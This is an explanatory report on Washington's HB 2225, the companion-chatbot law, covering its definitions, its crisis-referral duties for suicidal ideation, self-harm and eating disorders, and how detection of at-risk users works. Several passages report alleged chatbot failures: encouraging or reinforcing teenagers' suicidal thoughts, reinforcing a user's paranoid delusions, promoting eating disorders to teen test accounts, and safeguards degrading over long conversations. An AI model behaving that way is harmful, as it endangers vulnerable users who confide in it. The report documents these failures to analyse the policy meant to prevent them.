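# Washington's HB 2225: crisis-response and self-harm safeguards for chatbot users

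## What the law requires and which chatbots it covers

Washington's House Bill 2225 regulates AI companion chatbots, which are AI systems that answer in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a person over many conversations. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, nobody may offer such a chatbot to people in Washington without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) and expressions of self-harm. Section 5 of the enacted text, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires the chatbot's operator to have reasonable methods for identifying such expressions, including those that concern eating disorders. An automated or human response must then refer the user to crisis resources, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep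 the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to commit it, and must publish the details of the protocol and the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year.

These duties cover users of every age because section 5 has no age limit, although an early news article, *Washington Gov. Bob Ferguson calls for regulations on AI chatbot companions* (Nickelsburg, 2026), described the referral to mental health services as a protection for underage users. Every user must also get a notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. For minors, section 4 requires this notice hourly, along with reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and techniques that prolong an emotional attachment.

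The law does not require operators to warn users against relying on the chatbot for medical advice, or to tell them that it is no health care professional. An earlier draft did, and Government Technology's *Washington May Push AI Companies to Add Mental Health Safeguards* listed the warning among the bill's requirements, but the House removed it before passing the bill.

### Companion chatbots and the origin of the bill

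A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies, and it picks up details of a user's life and tastes over time. Millions of people use such chatbots as friends, mentors or romantic partners, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later California bill. A bill analysis for the California Legislature names Replika and Character.ai as platforms marketed as companions, and contrasts them with general-use models such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The two groups differ more in marketing than in use, since people confide in general assistants too. About one-third of US teenagers report relying on an AI chatbot for emotional support, Nickelsburg wrote in January 2026.

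Governor Bob Ferguson asked for the bill after several teenagers who had used chatbots died by suicide. One of them had formed a strong attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and the company later stopped open-ended chats with minors. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits that blamed their chatbots for teenagers' mental health crises, while a case over another teenager's suicide, involving OpenAI's ChatGPT, was still in litigation. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* reported that families in several of the lawsuits allege the chatbots encouraged or reinforced suicidal thoughts at crucial moments and did not steer the children toward outside help. Settlements leave these allegations untested, but section 5 closely matches them by requiring a referral to outside help and a limit on encouragement. Ferguson made the bill one of his top priorities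 for the session, according to KNKX's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026).

Legislators prefiled the bill on 31 December 2025. The House passed it 69–28 on 17 February 2026, and the Senate passed an amended version 43–5 on 6 March. The House accepted the Senate's changes 74–21 on 11 March (roll calls in FastDemocracy, *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*, 2026). Governor Ferguson signed the bill on 24 March, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

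Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the others, including Washington's, take effect in 2027. All twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring users to help. The laws differ much more in which chatbots they cover.

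### The definitions

Section 2 defines an AI companion chatbot as an AI system that meets all three of the following conditions. It has "a natural language interface", so a person can write or speak to it in ordinary words. It gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs", including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features. It also "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

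The legislature did not define "human-like", "relationship" or "interaction". Section 3 requires the AI-status notice at the beginning of "the interaction" and then every three hours during "continued interaction", which makes sense only if an interaction is a whole sitting and not a single message. On that reading, memory matters most in deciding whether the law covers a chatbot, because one that keeps nothing once the user closes the window would have trouble sustaining a relationship across several sittings. The law also defines artificial intelligence to include machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models, so a program that picks prewritten replies by fixed rules is probably not covered.

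An operator is any individual, company or other body that "makes available or controls access to" such a chatbot for Washington users. A user is a natural person who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use" and is not an operator, a developer or an agent of either. A firm whose chatbot has no personal users in Washington is therefore not an operator, and the law places no duty on it.

Section 2 then takes four kinds of product out of the definition:

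- Bots that a business uses only for customer service, technical assistance, internal research, its own operations, or productivity and analysis tied to source information. The exclusion holds if the bot does not keep up a relationship from one interaction to the next "and" generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.
- Bots inside a video game, gaming system or gaming application that reply only about the game. They must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics.
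- Stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant, as long as the device does not sustain a relationship "or" generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.
- Narrowly tailored educational tools in school or instructional settings, if their sole design purpose is to support specific, curriculum-aligned learning objectives and they offer no open-ended conversational companionship.

The exclusion for business bots joins two disqualifying behaviors with "and", while the exclusion for smart speakers joins them with "or". Read literally, a smart speaker loses its exclusion if it does either, but a customer-service bot loses its exclusion only if it does both. A court could also read the "and" more strictly and require a business bot to avoid each one. The difference matters because plenty of business software remembers its customers without provoking an emotional response. California's law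 has a very similar list of exclusions but attaches no such condition to customer-service bots.

### From required behaviours to a capability test

The definition was originally much narrower. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026), in its 31 December version, covered a system that simulated a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, asking unprompted personal or emotion-based questions, and sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user. A House committee's January rewrite, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), made explicit that a chatbot had to do "all of the following" to be covered.

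Critics disagreed about whether this test covers too little or too much. Jon Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter, told the House committee that it had a loophole. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he argued that a developer could avoid the law by having the chatbot make leading statements instead of asking questions, and he suggested deleting or rewording the condition about questions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, thought the test too loose. In its letter on the Senate's companion bill, CCIA (2026) called "personal or emotion-based questions" an open-ended phrase and asked whether it would cover customer-service chatbots, productivity tools with a conversational interface, or wellness apps that respond to users about their goals.

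Pincus had the stronger point under the wording at the time. A chatbot met the test only if it showed all three behaviours, so dropping one was enough to avoid coverage, and a support bot would not have met it just by asking a stray personal question.

On 17 February, the House replaced the bill's entire text with a floor amendment by its sponsor, Representative Lisa Callan. That day it passed an earlier version of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), containing the definition that is now law. Under the first draft, an operator could have avoided coverage by changing what its chatbot did, but it would now have to change what the chatbot is able to do.

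Under the first draft, a company would have needed no crisis protocol for a chatbot that never asks about feelings and only answers what users ask, even if a user mentioned wanting to die. Oregon, whose governor signed a similar law a week after Washington's, kept the three behaviours and covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, therefore calls Oregon's definition behaviour-based and those of Washington and California capability-based. A chatbot that remembers its users but never asks an unprompted emotional question can fall under Washington's law but not Oregon's.

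Ferguson's office partly modelled the bill on California's law, his policy adviser Beau Perschbacher told a committee, according to Government Technology. But Washington's legislators left out California's requirement that a companion chatbot be capable of meeting a user's "social needs". The grammar of California's definition suggests that this requirement narrows the law's scope, because a system must meet it as well as give human-like responses, though Gluck thinks it may widen the scope. Without the requirement, the maker of a plain productivity assistant can't use it to claim an exemption in Washington, as it might otherwise have argued.

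Some other states define chatbots more broadly than Washington does. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation and interaction, whether or not it can sustain a relationship.

### The definition applied

The most important case is the general-purpose assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT. It has a natural language interface and gives adaptive, human-like replies. If it can also recall last week's conversation about a divorce and continue it, it is hard to argue that it cannot sustain a relationship. The definition does not mention purpose, so the assistant's main purpose makes no difference. Gluck thinks the capability-based approach may capture multipurpose tools such as tutors and assistants even when companionship is not their primary function. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) similarly wrote that many general-purpose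 language models will be subject to California's law. Nickelsburg also took the Washington proposal to apply to "tools like ChatGPT".

The only virtual assistant that the enacted text excludes is the one in a stand-alone speaker, which does not include an app on a phone or a website. The text therefore does not support Hunton's summary, which lists "general virtual assistants" among the excluded products. The legislature's findings in section 1 offer some support for a narrower reading. They use the phrases "digital companionship" and "commonly referred to as AI companion chatbots", and few people would call an office assistant a companion chatbot. Findings can help a court interpret an unclear definition, but these are unlikely to be enough to exclude ChatGPT from this one. Coverage is less clear for an assistant that has no memory between sessions, or one whose user has switched memory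 off. In the second case, the system is still "able" to do what the definition describes, even if it does not do so for that user.

An airline chatbot that handles a refund and keeps no information about the passenger is excluded, and it may not meet the basic definition anyway. The law is harder to apply when a retailer gives its bot a name, a personality and a memory for each customer's birthday. A company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty "may easily stray" into regulated territory, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC*. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) found the same uncertainty about systems that retain user information and personalise their responses. The retailer has to determine whether the bot still serves "only" customer service and whether its outputs are "likely to elicit emotional responses". The text does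 not specify which emotions count, though the legislature is unlikely to have meant a customer's irritation at a refused refund.

A blacksmith in a role-playing game who can produce only lines about the game is excluded. The exclusion is hard to meet if the character runs on a general language model, as studios increasingly want, because the character must be one that "cannot discuss" mental health or self-harm. If a player types that he wants to kill himself and the blacksmith stays in character and offers a sword, the studio may keep its exclusion, but the player gets no help. If the studio adds a reply that breaks character and gives the number of a crisis line, somebody could argue that the character now discusses self-harm. A fixed referral message is probably not a discussion, and it would be perverse to penalise a studio for adding one, but the text does not address the point. Even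 without the exclusion, the law would cover the game only if the character could sustain a relationship with the player across sittings.

The law does not cover an algebra tutoring chatbot that follows a school's syllabus and declines to chat about anything else. The House version had a broader exclusion, which left educational entities and chatbots specifically for educational purposes out of the definition of operator. A Senate amendment replaced this with the present exclusion for narrow tools, which is close to what the Washington State PTA had requested. It is unclear whether the exclusion still applies when a family uses the same tutor at home, which may not count as an "instructional setting", or when a tutor encourages a discouraged pupil and asks about her day. Gluck observes that the law could still cover more interactive educational tools, since the exclusion does not extend to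 open-ended companionship.

Washington's law has no exclusion for therapy apps, whereas Oregon exempts software that supports patient or resident care in a facility. A therapy app that runs on a language model and builds rapport with its user from week to week clearly fits Washington's definition, and it is also the kind of product where lacking a crisis protocol would be most dangerous. The wellness apps in CCIA's letter are more varied. An app that counts glasses of water and congratulates the user in fixed phrases does not give adaptive, human-like responses, but one that talks with a user about why she has stopped looking after herself does. A therapy program built entirely from scripts and decision rules may not be covered because, as explained above, it is not artificial intelligence in the law's sense, although its users might be just as much at risk.

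Whether the law covers workplace accounts depends mostly on the phrase "personal use". An employee who asks the company's assistant to summarise a contract is not a user, and Gluck notes that the phrase may exclude enterprise and workplace uses. But the phrase describes what the person is doing, not who pays for the account. An employee who tells the same assistant that she cannot go on is arguably interacting with it for personal use at that moment. If so, the assistant's provider may be an operator with respect to her, unless the business exclusion applies. That exclusion requires the bot to serve "only" business purposes. An employer's written rule against private conversations would help the provider's case, but it would not show that such conversations never happen.

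### Firms that only supply the model

Many companion chatbots run on a language model that another company built. Up to 17 February, both House drafts defined an operator as anyone who "makes available, develops, or controls access to" a companion chatbot, and "develops" might have covered the companies that built the underlying models. CCIA quoted this definition and said it was so broad that a wide range of businesses might have to comply. Both drafts also exempted the underlying general-purpose AI models, except those "directly offered, configured, or deployed" as an AI companion and those that "behave as an AI companion".

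The House deleted the word "develops" and the exemption on the same day. The Senate's bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), adopted the capability test and dropped "develops" but kept the exemption. In late February, a House committee considered removing the exemption from the Senate bill too, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee Advances Three Bills* (2026), an AI-generated meeting summary.

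Perschbacher defended the deletion at a hearing on 20 February as a way to reduce ambiguity. Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill to regulate AI* (2026), again an AI-generated summary, gives none of his reasoning, but the exemption's wording makes his claim plausible. Almost any capable language model will behave as a companion if someone talks to it as one, so the exception for models that "behave as an AI companion" could have left the exemption covering almost nothing. Suppliers would have had an exemption that nobody could apply with confidence.

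Under the current law, whether a company is an operator depends on whether it makes the chatbot available or controls access to it. Suppose a start-up builds a companion app on a model that it rents from a large laboratory. The start-up is plainly the operator. The laboratory makes the model available to the start-up and can cut it off, but does not deal with the app's users. The better reading is that the laboratory is not an operator, and the removal of "develops" supports that reading. A plaintiff could reply that the legislature considered an express exemption for suppliers and struck it. That reply is weaker if the aim was only to remove a confusing clause, though according to the summary, the committee was still debating whether the scope was clear enough without it. A laboratory that also runs its own chat app for the public is still the operator of that app.

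### The charge of vagueness

The industry's broader complaint was that the bill covered too much. Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association told legislators that "extreme cases" were driving bills that would cover a much larger set of AI tools, Government Technology reported. This criticism fairly describes the capability test, but it is a less convincing objection to the crisis protocol, because a suicidal user needs a referral just as much when the product was meant for drafting emails.

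The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation made a more detailed objection in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), a comment to both chambers dated 26 February. It argued that vague definitions and requirements "would make compliance a guessing game". Its examples came from the rules for minors. It said the bill did not explain what steps a company should take to learn a user's age, and that terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" would lead to litigation over tone and intent. By contrast, it described the crisis protocol and the AI-status notice as "far more concrete" than any attempt to regulate emotional tone.

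Reason Foundation also proposed an affirmative defence, a rule that lets a defendant avoid liability by proving certain facts. An operator would have qualified by taking reasonable steps to disclose that the service is AI, to prevent it from claiming to be human, and to adopt a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. The defence would not have applied to the rules on sexual content and manipulative techniques for minors. The legislature did not adopt it, so an operator that misjudges whether the law covers its chatbot has no good-faith defence in the statute. Under the state's Consumer Protection Act, that operator may face a private lawsuit as well as one from the attorney general. A retailer unsure whether the law covers its friendly loyalty chatbot can adopt a crisis protocol that the law may not require, or remove the chatbot's memory and make its tone less personal.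 CCIA warned that some companies would instead stop offering chatbots in Washington, and it expected smaller firms to face the most pressure.

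## What counts as suicidal ideation or self-harm

The operator of a covered chatbot must have a crisis protocol for responding when a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm. Section 2 of the enacted text defines self-harm as "intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to cause death", but the law doesn't define suicidal ideation. Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, but for a technical term they often look to the profession that uses it, so clinical usage is the best available guide.

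### Suicidal thoughts

Many clinicians grade suicidal thoughts with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions that the psychologist Kelly Posner and colleagues developed at Columbia University. The scale has five levels of ideation. Level 1 is passive, meaning the person wishes to be dead but does not think of ending their life, and the other four are active.

| Level | What the person thinks | How a user might put it |
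|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | Wants to be dead, with no thought of causing it | "I wish I could fall asleep and not wake up." |
| 2. Non-specific active thoughts | Thinks of suicide, but not of how | "I keep thinking about killing myself." |
| 3. Method without intent | Has considered a method but does not mean to act | "I've thought about how, but I never would." |
| 4. Intent without a plan | Has some intention of acting, but no worked-out details | "I think I'm really going to do it." |
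| 5. Plan and intent | Has worked out details and means to carry them out | "I've picked the day." |

Triage guides for the scale's short version commonly treat levels 4 and 5, and any suicidal behaviour in the past three months, as high risk. Washington's law doesn't grade risk this way. It requires at least a referral to crisis resources, whether a user is thinking about suicide in general terms or has chosen a day to attempt suicide.

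Whether the law covers level 1, a wish to be dead, is less certain. The Columbia scale counts it as ideation, but the National Institute of Mental Health describes suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide, which a wish to be dead may not meet on its own. The wider reading suits section 5 better because the section exists to get people help early, and an operator can seldom tell from one sentence whether a wish to be dead is only passive.

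Oregon's law refers to suicidal "intent" as well as ideation, and Gluck suggests that this may require more sensitive detection. The difference is probably small for suicide, because intent is a more severe level of ideation on the Columbia scale.

### Suicidal acts and other self-injury

The Columbia scale records behaviour separately from thoughts. A suicide attempt is a potentially self-injurious act that a person carries out with at least some wish to die, even if no injury results. The scale also records attempts that the person or somebody else stopped in time, and preparations such as writing a note. In non-suicidal self-injury, people hurt themselves on purpose without wishing to die, often to relieve unbearable feelings. It needs different care from suicidal behaviour, but many people do both, and self-injury without suicidal intent is a risk factor for a later suicide attempt.

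Washington's definition of self-harm covers self-injury with or without intent to die, so an operator does not have to determine whether a user who cut herself was suicidal before referring her to help. New York already had the same definition, apart from a comma, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* shows. Gluck calls Washington's version "relatively minimal" and open to interpretation.

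HB 2225 does not clearly cover urges to self-harm. Oregon's law expressly covers "self-harm ideation or intent", while Washington's refers to "expressions of self-harm". An operator could argue that a user who wants to cut herself, but has not done so, has expressed no self-injury, but this argument is weak because a protocol that applied only after an injury would defeat its purpose. A suicide attempt that caused no injury also falls outside the literal definition, though anyone who describes a recent one has almost certainly expressed suicidal ideation too.

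### Eating disorders

Section 5 requires reasonable methods for identifying "expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders". This wording is unchanged from the original bill. Slides from WaTech (2025), Washington's technology agency, had already cited safety tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which chatbots promoted eating disorders to teenage test accounts.

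Eating disorders don't fit the definition of self-harm well. A person with anorexia typically restricts food out of fear of gaining weight and may believe she is becoming healthier, and a person with binge-eating disorder loses control over how much he eats. Neither necessarily intends injury, and researchers who study self-injury usually leave eating disorders out because the damage is indirect. The case for including them is practical, since eating disorders can kill and often occur alongside self-injury and suicidal thoughts.

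On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only people who starve or purge to hurt themselves. Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) uses wording closer to that meaning, "eating-disorder related self-harm". In Washington the wider reading is stronger, because starving oneself to cause injury is already intentional self-injury, and the narrow reading would make the added words almost redundant. Section 2 also allows departures from its definitions where "the context clearly requires otherwise".

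The legislature mentioned eating disorders only in the duty to detect. The duty to refer lists no conditions, so it should apply to any user whom the protocol identifies. The limit on the chatbot's own output mentions only self-harm, so it is less clear whether it covers advice on extreme fasting.

An eating disorder is also a diagnosis, but users write about food, weight and guilt rather than naming a diagnosis. Connecticut's law uses the looser term "disordered eating" in a separate rule for minors, according to DLA Piper (2026). Gluck worries that operators will struggle to separate harmful language from benign talk about health.

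### From "self-harm" to "harm" and back

HB 2225 originally required a protocol for "suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm". In January 2026, a House committee's substitute bill changed "self-harm" to "harm" in that requirement, in the duty to publish the protocol, and in the statement of intent. The engrossed House version shows that the floor amendment of 17 February kept "harm" in all three places.

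The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), the committee version of the Senate's companion bill, kept "self-harm", as did the later engrossed version. The Senate restored "self-harm" in all three places when it amended the House bill in March.

On its own, the phrase "expressions of harm by users" could have covered a threat to kill a partner, or even a scheme to cheat a relative. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025) records a New York proposal for a protocol that would also address possible physical and financial harm to others. New York's law in force requires a protocol only for suicidal ideation and self-harm, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025).

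The Washington House may not have meant "harm" to include violence against others. Its drafts did not define the word, and their detailed provisions required operators to identify only suicidal ideation and self-harm. An operator would have needed a protocol for "addressing" harm without knowing which signs to look for, and the only resources the drafts named were a suicide hotline and a crisis text line. A drafting mistake would explain this mismatch at least as well as a plan to cover violence. Either way, it is hard to argue that the enacted law covers threats to others, because the legislature had the wider word "harm" in its drafts and went back to "self-harm".

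"Emotional crisis" carries even less legal weight. The statement of intent lists it beside self-harm and suicidal ideation, but section 5 never mentions it. If a user is panicking because her husband has just left, but has no thoughts of dying or hurting herself, the operator does not have to give her a referral. A plaintiff could cite the phrase to argue for a broad reading of an ambiguous message, but a statement of intent does not create a duty by itself.

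Several other states went further, adding categories such as severe emotional crises, violence to others and eating disorders, according to Tobey and colleagues. Connecticut's protocol must cover "imminent physical violence" as well as suicide risk and self-harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). Georgia's must address "severe harm or related emotional crises", and severe harm includes significant physical injury "due to threats of violence".

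Although Georgia's trigger is wider in other respects, it defines severe harm by injury from suicide, attempted suicide or self-harm, and does not mention suicidal thoughts. Washington's law explicitly covers "suicidal ideation". In Georgia, a user who wishes to be dead may therefore be covered only by the statute's vague wording about emotional crises.

### Messages that mention death without a clear risk

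If a novelist asks a chatbot to help write a scene in which a character decides to end her life, the character's thoughts do not count, because Section 5 concerns ideation and self-harm "by users". But the law has no exemption for fiction, and people sometimes present their own thoughts as a story. A clinician would want to know whether the character's troubles resemble the writer's, and whether the questions about method go beyond what the scene needs. If the writer says that she feels the same way as the character, the protocol applies.

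Figures of speech are easier to classify in principle. "This commute is killing me" expresses no suicidal ideation under any definition. But "I can't do this anymore" might refer to a job, a marriage or being alive, and a clinician would ask which the person meant. The law neither requires nor forbids a clarifying question. How often software confuses an idiom with a real risk depends on the detector.

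The words "by users" also matter when someone writes that a friend has been talking about suicide. The friend is not the user, so the text does not clearly require a referral. Giving one is still sensible, since 988 also takes calls from people worried about someone else. A clinician would ask whether the friend is alone, whether she has the means to hurt herself and how soon she might act. They would also consider whether the "friend" is really the person writing.

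Suppose a user mentions that he tried to kill himself fifteen years ago and has been well since. He has expressed no current suicidal ideation. But if the attempt injured him, it meets the statutory definition of self-harm, which has no time limit, so the law, read literally, calls for a referral. An operator could answer that section 5 refers to "crisis resources" and that a man describing his recovery is not in crisis. Clinicians would take the history seriously, because a past attempt is one of the strongest known risk factors for suicide. They would ask when it happened and whether he has had suicidal thoughts lately. A short, unalarming mention of 988 would satisfy the literal reading with little burden on him.

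Assisted dying raises a conflict between two Washington laws. The state's Death with Dignity Act allows adults whose providers expect them to die of a terminal disease within six months to obtain medication to end their lives. Actions that comply with the act are not suicide "for any purpose", so a terminally ill woman who asks how to qualify probably does not trigger HB 2225's protocol by that question alone. However, HB 2225 has no express exception for assisted dying, and a cautious operator might think that taking lethal medication looks like intentional self-injury.

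Her doctors would want to know her prognosis, how much pain she is in, whether she is depressed, and whether her wish has been steady. The Death with Dignity Act requires a counselling referral if a provider suspects a psychiatric disorder is impairing the patient's judgment. If she adds that she may not wait for the legal process, she has expressed suicidal ideation in the ordinary sense.

### Risk without a wish to die

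Pincus wrote to the House committee about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions and told him that his mother was watching him. Section 5 does not require a response to a user with similar beliefs who voices no wish to die or hurt himself, however ill he seems. Even the House's word "harm" might not have covered him if he expressed only fear, and Connecticut's rule depends on signs of imminent violence.

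A clinician would regard this as a possible emergency and urgently ask whether he feels threatened by a particular person, whether voices are telling him to act, and whether he has a weapon. Partly because of this case, Pincus asked the committee to extend the ban on manipulative engagement techniques to adults. The legislature kept the ban limited to minors, so neither it nor the crisis protocol protects an adult in this man's position.

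The dieter is the reverse case, because the text covers her even though she may see no danger. She asks for low-calorie recipes, which is ordinary, but over several weeks she also writes that she skips meals, feels disgust after eating and hides this from her family. Even if no single message mentions illness or injury, together they suggest an eating disorder, and on the wider reading of section 5 the operator should have a reasonable way of noticing. A clinician would ask about fainting, vomiting, laxatives, recent weight change and suicidal thoughts, and would not rule out an eating disorder just because the user's weight was normal. If she has no suicidal thoughts, a suicide hotline is an odd first place to send her, though the law's phrase "appropriate crisis resources" allows for a better one.

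### A broad or a narrow trigger

The argument for a broad trigger is that many people at risk hint at suicidal thoughts, joke about them or deny them, so a protocol that responds only to a stated plan will miss these people. A needless referral usually irritates the user only briefly, but someone may die if a necessary one is missed. Delusional users are another reason for a broad trigger, because some of the most dangerous conversations contain no suicidal statement.

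Supporters of a narrow trigger answer that a user who gets a hotline number whenever she sounds sad may learn to ignore it, or stop confiding in anything that might respond that way. Wider triggers also require operators to examine more of what people write about their private lives. Reason Foundation argued that subjective standards in the bill would encourage restrictions that "sweep in even benign interactions". It was criticizing the rules for minors, not the crisis protocol, but the criticism would also apply to a duty to detect every "emotional crisis", because operators could not easily tell when they had complied.

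The case for a broad definition is stronger for thoughts of suicide than for violence or general distress. Statements of passive ideation are recognisable, and the law requires only a mild response to them. But a suicide hotline is a poor response to a threat against somebody else. A legislature that wanted to cover such threats would also have to decide whom the operator should contact, how certain the operator should be before doing so, and whether to involve the police.

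## Detecting a user at risk: what "reasonable methods" means

An operator's system has to detect that a user is at risk before the chatbot can refer them to a crisis line. HB 2225 requires "reasonable methods" for this, but it doesn't specify a technique or a minimum accuracy, or assign an agency to test detectors. The operator must both maintain and implement its protocol, so a written policy that no software carries out would not be enough. The duty concerns what users express, so it doesn't require operators to identify suicidal thoughts that users hide from the chatbot or to predict who will attempt suicide.

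### How a service detects risk

The simplest detector is a list of words and phrases. Software compares each message with the list and flags any match, such as "kill myself". This takes little computing power, and anyone checking the system can see why it flagged a message. But a list misses a user who misspells the phrase, uses slang or writes that everyone would be better off without her. It also flags song lyrics and history homework that contain a listed phrase.

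A trained classifier handles varied wording better. Developers label thousands of messages as risky or not, then train a small model to estimate how likely a new message is to be risky. Many classifiers first convert the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The operator then chooses a threshold. A lower one catches more people at risk but also flags more people who are not. Anthropic runs this general kind of classifier on conversations in its Claude app, where it flags both apparent personal disclosures and fiction about suicide. A classifier that looks at one message at a time can't detect that "thanks for everything, goodbye" came after two hours of talk about hopelessness. Classifiers can also misjudge the messages they do see. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's systems had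 let through content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

A large language model can instead read the whole conversation and judge whether it suggests the user is at risk. The chatbot may do this itself while composing its reply, or a separate model may check the transcript. This method is the most likely to distinguish a novelist from a person describing her own plans, because it can weigh context. But it is slower and more expensive, can give different answers when run twice on the same conversation, and can be less accurate when the conversation is long.

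Large services combine these techniques. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. Ash looks for risk as it talks, while a separate system scans the user's messages without access to Ash's replies. In that system, an embedding classifier flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model checks the flags. If the language model confirms a risk, the app shows crisis resources and monitors Ash's output more closely for up to five turns. Because the two systems are independent, the classifier still works if Ash makes a mistake.

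Human reviewers can catch misunderstandings that software does not. OpenAI uses them for Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify in a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff review each case before any notice is sent, aiming to finish in under an hour. Reviewers see only what the software flags, so they can remove false alarms but cannot find cases it missed. There may also be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with disturbing content among millions of messages. ChatGPT can also alert the parents of teenagers with linked accounts, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that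 this safeguard failed.

### Risk that builds over a long conversation

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a hotline when they first mentioned suicide, then many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules.

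In a long conversation, a detector can miss a clear statement of risk among hundreds of other turns. It can also miss risk that builds up without any such statement.

In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models miss suicidal ideation when it appears deep in a conversation. They took 400 statements, which clinicians had checked for the presence or absence of suicidal ideation, and inserted them up to 200 turns into psychotherapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether suicidal ideation was present. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

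The models' scores fell as the conversations grew longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 at both the start and 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. The decline is a reason to test detectors on long conversations, but not to assume that a human reader would do better. Repeating the instructions to the model recovered most of the loss on therapy transcripts, which is a simple fix for an operator.

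A dieter may reveal an eating disorder over several weeks without any single message showing it. OpenAI addresses this problem with "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. Without them, ChatGPT could miss the risk if a user mentioned suicide on Monday, then opened a new chat on Tuesday and asked a question that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell from these percentages how many failures remain.

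Keeping track of risk signals between conversations is especially important under HB 2225, because the law covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across interactions. An operator will have trouble calling its methods reasonable if its chatbot stores a user's favourite band but its detector keeps no record of a suicidal message from the night before.

### Why most flags can be wrong

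Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 1,500 (0.15%) of whom express risk, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90%. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any actual product.

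| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Real cases missed | 150 | 150 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

At 99% specificity, almost nine flags in ten are wrong, because the system flags 9,985 of the 998,500 users who are not at risk and only 1,350 of the 1,500 who are. Raising specificity to 99.9% removes most of the false flags. The table holds sensitivity constant, but an operator who achieves the higher specificity just by raising the threshold will usually miss more real cases.

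The 0.15% base rate matches OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI did not revise that rate in its February and May 2026 updates. But *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, so the same rate would now mean about 1.35 million people a week.

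HB 2225 probably covers a larger share of users, because it also includes suicidal thoughts without a plan, self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in measurement can change the estimate considerably.

A detector that judges each message separately needs much higher specificity than the table suggests. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. If its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of being wrongly flagged at least once.

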